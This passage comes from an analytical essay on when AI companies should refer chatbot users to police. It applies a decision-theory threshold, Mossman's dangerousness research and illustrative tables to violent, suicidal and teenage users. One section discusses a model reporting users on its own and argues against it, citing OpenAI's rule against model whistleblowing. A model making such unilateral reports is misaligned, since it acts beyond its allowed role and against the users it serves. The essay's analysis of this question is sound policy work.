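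It would also take a lot of cases. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are equivalent to about 800 a year. Suppose 1% of these people would commit a serious attack if they were not referred, and a referral halved that risk. A simple randomised comparison would need about 4,700 referred users, and as many similar users who were not referred, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the current rate, OpenAI would take almost six years to refer that many. If researchers counted any assault, and referrals reduced the share of users who committed one from 10% to 5%, about 430 in each group would be enough. Comparing reviewers would require more cases in both examples, because many users would get the same decision from any reviewer.

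OpenAI could publish simpler figures much sooner, in the Community Safety Report it has promised for early 2027. It could say how long each referral took, whether the police already knew the person, whether they found weapons, and whether anyone got hurt when they visited. The police hold most of this information, so OpenAI would first have to persuade them to share it.

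## Where a reporting threshold should lie

Nobody has measured how many attacks AI companies' referrals prevent, but the companies still have to decide whom to refer. A rule from decision theory shows what that decision depends on, even when the numbers are uncertain. It uses four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the user will act if nobody reports him
- *B*, the good a report does if he would have acted, which is the harm of the attack multiplied by the chance that the report prevents it
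- *C*, the harm a report does if he would not have acted, such as a frightening visit from armed police
- *D*, the loss from users who stop disclosing things, divided by the number of reports

On average, a report does pB of good and (1 − p)C + D of harm. The company should therefore report the user only if:

pB > (1 − p)C + D

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (C + D) ÷ (B + C)

As an invented example, suppose a mistaken police referral does 1 unit of harm, an attack does 1,000, and referring a would-be attacker has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack. B is then 100. If reports silenced nobody, D would be zero and the threshold would be 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The company should then call the police even about some users who are 99% likely to be harmless. Out of 100 such referrals, 99 would be mistakes, with a total harm of 99. The other would have a one-in-ten chance of preventing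 an attack, and that chance is worth 100.

If referrals prevented only one attack in 100, B would be 10 and the threshold would rise to 9%. A company therefore can't tell where its threshold should be without knowing how often its referrals prevent attacks.

### How silence raises the threshold

Suppose the company makes 800 referrals a year, about OpenAI's current rate. Some dangerous users whom the chatbot would have talked out of violence now keep quiet, and a few of them attack. With the same values as before, the threshold depends heavily on how many do:

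| Extra attacks a year because of silence | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 10 | 11% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% |
| 80 | 100 | 100% |

The last row shows Kipnis's position. If D is as large as B, even certainty that a user will attack doesn't justify a report. Eighty is also the number of attacks that 800 referrals would prevent if all of them concerned real attackers.

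No study shows which row is most accurate. The research on confidentiality suggests that a reporting rule could silence between one in seven people and nearly all of them, depending on who they are and what they would have to admit, but it doesn't show how many attacks would result.

Dividing the loss equally among the reports may also be wrong, because users may fall silent after hearing that the company calls the police, without knowing how often it does so. In that case, 100 referrals a year would silence about as many people as 800, and leaving out one doubtful referral would not restore anyone's trust. The company should then count the loss when deciding whether to make reports at all, but not when deciding whom to report. In the row with eight extra attacks, its referrals would together have to prevent more than eight attacks a year to be worth making. If they did, the threshold for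 each user would be 1%, not 11%.

### Mossman's case against a risk threshold

Psychiatrists face a similar choice when they decide whether to confine a patient. Mossman (1995), in *Dangerousness Decisions*, derived a threshold for a hospital stay of three to seven days. He proposed asking people what risk of being attacked they would accept to avoid such a stay. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 1% treats an attack as 100 times as bad as a needless stay, which gives a threshold of about 1%.

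Mossman assumed that people's answers would nearly always fall between 0.1% and 10%. But when he and Kathleen Hart surveyed college students, 28% said they would rather have a man attack them with a knife than spend three days in hospital against their will. For those students, the threshold would be at least 50%.

Mossman then imagined emergency patients of whom 0.4% would be violent, and a test with an AUC of about 0.92, better than any of the violence instruments described earlier. With a threshold of about 1%, psychiatrists would confine 26 harmless patients for each violent one. Psychiatrists with different but reasonable values could confine anywhere from 7 to 75. One who confined 75 might therefore predict violence just as well as one who confined 7. Mossman concluded that when such a decision turns out badly, critics can seldom show that it was wrong at the time.

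Mossman quotes the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum's observation that courts had never specified the threshold for a duty to protect "with any precision". In a 2008 talk covered in *Psychiatrists Lack Crystal Balls to Predict Patient Violence*, Mossman said that the cut-offs found in studies differed by as much as five orders of magnitude, which is the difference, for example, between acting at a risk of 10% and acting at a risk of one in a million.

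Mossman (2006), in *Critique of Pure Risk Assessment or, Kant Meets Tarasoff*, proposed giving up on such a threshold. Together with the talk, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a therapist's duty depends on how dangerous a patient is, someone has to state how much danger is enough.
2. No court has done so, and people disagree too much about the value of safety and liberty to settle on a figure.
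3. Better instruments would not solve this, because they estimate the risk without showing what level of risk justifies action.
4. Therapists should also treat patients as people who make choices, and not as statistical sources of risk to others.
5. The duty should therefore arise when a patient makes an explicit, credible threat.

Ohio has a law of this kind. According to the report on the talk, therapists there are liable only if they fail to act on an explicit, credible and imminent threat against an identifiable victim, from a patient with the means and intent to carry it out. Such a rule might not have applied even to Darren Zhou, if his lawyer was right that he owned no guns.

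Mossman's rule is attractive to AI companies because users choose what they write but don't choose to be young or male. However, to call a threat "credible", a reviewer still needs to know how likely the user must be to carry it out. On a service with a billion users, a great many people will write explicit threats they don't mean.

Disagreement about the exact figure also matters less than Mossman suggests. People with thresholds anywhere from 0.1% to 10% would all report a user with a 50% chance of attacking, and none would report a user with a one-in-a-million chance. A company could publish a range and explain how it decides cases within it.

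### A platform with a billion users

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a service's billion users will carry out an attack within a year. The company's software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it flags 900 of the attackers and about a million other people. Reviewers then read every flagged conversation, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. After their review, 810 attackers and about 10,000 harmless users remain flagged, so the positive predictive value is about 7.5%.

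This is far more accurate than the predictions in the research. The odds that a user will attack are 900 times higher if the software flags the user, and another 90 times higher if the reviewer confirms the flag. A high-risk result from OxMIV only doubled the odds of violence. If the reviewers were as accurate as the clinicians in the OxMIV study, they would refer 360 attackers and 110,000 harmless users, so only about one referral in 300 would concern an attacker.

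At ten minutes each, a million flags would also take about 100 full-time staff a year to read, but Pulitzer Center describes the team at OpenAI as "tiny".

#### When reviewers repeat the software's mistakes

The 7.5% figure depends on reviewers recognising harmless users as reliably in flagged conversations as in ordinary ones, and they probably don't. The harmless users the software flags are those whose messages look dangerous, such as novelists, jokers and people venting their anger, so a reviewer who reads the same words may make the same mistake.

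Suppose that one in twenty of the million harmless users wrote something that nobody could tell from a real plan by reading it. Reviewers would pass on all 50,000 of them, along with 1% of the rest. The company might respond by having a second reviewer check every case:

| Stage | Attackers left | Harmless users left, separate mistakes | Share who will attack | Harmless users left, shared mistakes | Share who will attack |
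|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| One reviewer | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% | 59,500 | 1.3% |
| Two reviewers | 729 | 100 | 88% | 50,100 | 1.4% |

If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to each other's and to the software's, a second reading would make almost nine in ten referrals correct. But if they shared the same mistakes, it would barely improve accuracy and would miss another 81 attackers. To tell the remaining harmless users from the attackers, the company needs a different kind of information, such as whether the user has bought a gun or has been following the person he talks about.

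#### OpenAI's figures

With one reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the software's, the imaginary company would make about 10,800 referrals a year. OpenAI makes about 800 a year at its current rate. OpenAI may use a much higher threshold than the example, its software may flag fewer people, or its reviewers may not review every flag.

Far more users show signs of suicide risk. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million did so each week, roughly 80,000 times its weekly number of referrals. If it called the police about only one in 1,000 of these users, it would make 1,200 calls a week on top of its current 15 or so. Vaswani reports in *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week* that the company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

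OpenAI makes many reports when it doesn't have to predict what a user will do. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Those reports are about abuse material that already exists.

### A threshold for each response

A company can do many things besides calling the police, and the formula applies to each of them with different values of B, C and D. The values below are invented, on the same scale as before, for a user who may attack someone else:

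| Response | Attacks it prevents | B | C | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help, such as a crisis line | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Alert a contact the user has chosen | 1 in 20 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 250 |
| End the conversation | 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 100 |
| Call the police | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 in 29 |

In the platform example, a user flagged by the software has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of attacking. That is only enough to justify offering help, so the company can do this automatically. After a reviewer has read the conversation, the average chance is 7.5% if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is enough to call the police. If the two share mistakes, the chance is 1.3%, which is enough to alert a contact or end the conversation but not to call the police. The right response can therefore depend on whether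 the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes, which the company may never have measured.

These figures are averages, but the company should apply the threshold to each user. A group with an average risk of 1.3% may include a few people whose risk is 30%, so reviewers should look for them.

The table compares each response with doing nothing, but the police are rarely the only option. If a company has to choose between the police and a chosen contact, the extra good the police do must outweigh the extra harm. With the table's values, that raises the threshold for calling the police from 3.5% to 6.5%.

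Ending the conversation has a higher threshold than alerting a contact, even though it sounds milder. It does the user little harm, but it probably prevents few attacks, because he can open another chatbot or carry on planning alone. If it also removed a chance to dissuade him, B could be negative, and no level of risk would justify it. The chatbot can refuse to help with an attack without ending the conversation.

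Some precautions apply to everyone, so they don't require predicting who will be violent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to restrict what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The restriction makes ChatGPT less useful to some historians and journalists, but it doesn't send police to anyone's home.

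### What four common conditions add

Reporting rules often require a threat to be serious or imminent, or to name a victim, and some also require supporting evidence. These conditions affect different parts of the formula, so they are not interchangeable.

**Seriousness** increases B. Suppose a punch is ten times as bad as a mistaken referral. If a referral prevents one assault in ten, B is 1, which is less than the D of 2.5 in the table, so the company shouldn't call the police even if it is certain the user will punch someone. The worst crimes pose the opposite problem because they are so rare. Very few of the attacks in the Florida school study caused a serious injury. A company that counts every assault as a correct prediction will think its referrals are accurate, even if very few of them concern someone who would have killed.

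**Imminence** has little effect on p, since clinicians seem to predict violence about as well over months as over days. It mainly affects the alternatives to reporting. A company has time to try milder responses before a distant attack, but only the police may be fast enough to stop one tonight. A company should therefore use imminence to decide how quickly to act and whom to tell first. A detailed plan with a distant date may still deserve a referral, especially if the company is about to close the account and will no longer see what the user writes.

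**An identifiable victim** increases B because the police can warn her and help her stay safe. She may also know things the company doesn't, as Zhou's former girlfriend did. But a man who plans to shoot strangers in a crowd may do more harm than one who names a victim. So a company should require a name before it tries to warn the victim, but not before it calls the police.

Corroboration increases p, and it is the best way to correct shared mistakes because it comes from outside the conversation. Suppose a user has a 1.3% chance of attacking after review. If a recent gun purchase is ten times as common among real attackers as among the harmless people who reach this stage, confirming one would raise his chance to about 12%.

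*Assessing violence risk in Tarasoff situations* recommends starting from the facts of a particular threat rather than from base rates. It lists six factors to assess: attitudes that support violence, the capacity to carry it out, thresholds the person has already crossed, intent, other people's reactions, and refusal to comply with measures that reduce the risk. A chat log is a better source on attitudes and intent than on capacity or other people's reactions.

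*Tarasoff as a Duty to Treat* would set a similar threshold for therapists' liability. They would normally be liable only if they knew that a patient had genuinely threatened an identified person and had taken a step towards carrying out the threat. Even then, they would have to treat the patient, but wouldn't have to warn the victim or call the police unless the law required the same of people who aren't clinicians. An AI company can't treat anyone, so by this reasoning it would have no more duty than an ordinary bystander.

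Most companies need corroboration to justify calling the police, but only the police can check gun records or past complaints. A company could address this by asking officers to check their records before they visit anyone. If this cut the harm of a mistaken referral by nine-tenths, the threshold in the table would fall from 3.5% to 2.6%. The fall is small because most of the harm in that example comes from users who stop talking, and a more careful police response may not reassure them.

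### Suicidal users and teenagers

The reporting rule for an adult who may kill himself should differ from the rule for one who may kill someone else. His refusal of help deserves more weight because he is the person at risk. Police visits have doubtful benefits for suicidal people, which reduces B, and can injure or humiliate them, which increases C. D may also be much larger, because many users talk about suicide and some do so because they trust the conversation to stay private.

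Alerting a contact the user has chosen suits this case well. Suppose an alert prevents one suicide in ten, a needless alert does a twentieth of the harm of a mistaken police referral, and nobody stops confiding in the service, since everyone has agreed to the arrangement. If a suicide, like an attack, counts as 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken police referral, the threshold is about 1 in 2,000. By the rough estimate given earlier, someone who states a plan has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of dying by suicide within a year. That risk is high enough to justify alerting the contact, but far too low to justify sending the police.

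The main exception is an emergency already under way. If a user writes that he has taken an overdose, nobody needs to predict whether he will act, and an ambulance may save him. A company could have a separate rule for such emergencies, with paramedics as the first choice, without reporting everyone who talks about suicide. If a user plans to kill someone else and then himself, as Zhou did, the company should base its response on the danger to the other person.

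The case for telling someone is stronger when the user is a teenager. The law gives parents much of the responsibility for a child's safety, and a parent can lock up a gun, arrange treatment or watch the child overnight. Teenagers who are planning an attack seem especially likely to talk about it, judging by the FBI's study of shooters. A company could therefore alert a parent at a lower level of risk than it would require before calling the police.

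But teenagers also care a lot about what their parents find out, and a parent may be the cause of their distress. A company should not alert a parent whom the teenager describes as violent, so it needs another adult or a child protection service to contact instead. OpenAI has its models urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources themselves, which avoids the risk of alerting the wrong adult but depends on the teenager doing so.

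### Who should decide

#### The model

OpenAI doesn't let its models make reports. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models should behave, forbids them from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". Neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override this rule. Under the document, only the company itself can make referrals, after human review. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic.

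There are good reasons to keep the model out of the decision to report, even if it may make little difference to the user whether a model or a person sends their messages to the police. In the platform example, software acting alone would make a million reports, and 999 in every 1,000 would be wrong. A model also repeats its mistakes in similar conversations, so a single misunderstanding about crime fiction, for example, could send officers to thousands of homes. And users would have reason to distrust a chatbot's questions about guns or plans if it could call the police because of their answers.

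The best argument for letting the model decide whether to report a user is speed. A chatbot could call the police within seconds, whereas Anthropic took more than three days to report the man who threatened Dario Amodei. However, software can rank conversations by urgency and alert a reviewer at any hour, which would remove most of the delay and still leave the decision to a person.

Models may become better than human reviewers at assessing these conversations, if they aren't already. Human review would still be useful if reviewers could get information the model doesn't have. If they only reread the same conversation, the main reason to have them would be so that someone can be held responsible.

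#### The company's reviewers

Lior asks how a company's moderators can be expected to anticipate violence when even trained psychotherapists struggle to do so. She also warns that human oversight of automated systems in other fields has tended to weaken over time. Reviewers who dismiss 99 of every 100 flags may easily start to dismiss the remaining one too.

Companies also have their own interests. Fear of lawsuits may lead them to give C too little weight. Marple suspects a conflict of interest when a chatbot has helped with a plan, which would lead companies to give C too much weight.

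The conflict is clearest when the company is the target. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude, and the company handed over identifying information even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. The reports may still have been justified, since the chance of violence can exceed a threshold of 3.5% even when a threat is probably empty. But people who may be in danger themselves are badly placed to weigh the harm to the user. Someone outside the company should decide these cases, unless an attack is so close that there is no time to ask.

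#### An outside clinician

A crisis clinician could join the chat, with the user's agreement, to ask about weapons and plans, notice how he answers, and offer help. Clinicians have no special talent for judging strangers from a transcript, but talking to the user would give the clinician information that neither the software nor the reviewer had. The company needs that information if the software and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes. In the example with shared mistakes, about 60,000 users a year would reach this stage. If each conversation took an hour, the company would need about 35 full-time clinicians, which a company with a billion users could afford.

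Some users would refuse, but a refusal is weak evidence of danger, because people who were joking might refuse out of embarrassment. The arrangement might also make the clinician the user's therapist. She could then owe him confidentiality and owe his potential victim a duty to protect, so she would need to explain at the start what she might report.

In a workable process, software would flag conversations, a reviewer would dismiss the obvious fiction, and a clinician would offer to talk with the remaining users. The company would call the police if the risk still exceeded the threshold. If an attack seemed only hours away, it would call them without waiting for the clinician.

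None of these people is an expert on how many mistaken police visits are worth accepting to save a life. Mossman suggests that anyone answering such a question should imagine that either outcome could happen to them. Nearly everyone could be the victim of an attack, and any of the more than one billion people who use AI could be reported by mistake. A legislature or regulator can ask the public to weigh these risks, as Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission could when it writes its guidelines. Reviewers and clinicians can then be left to estimate how dangerous a particular user is.
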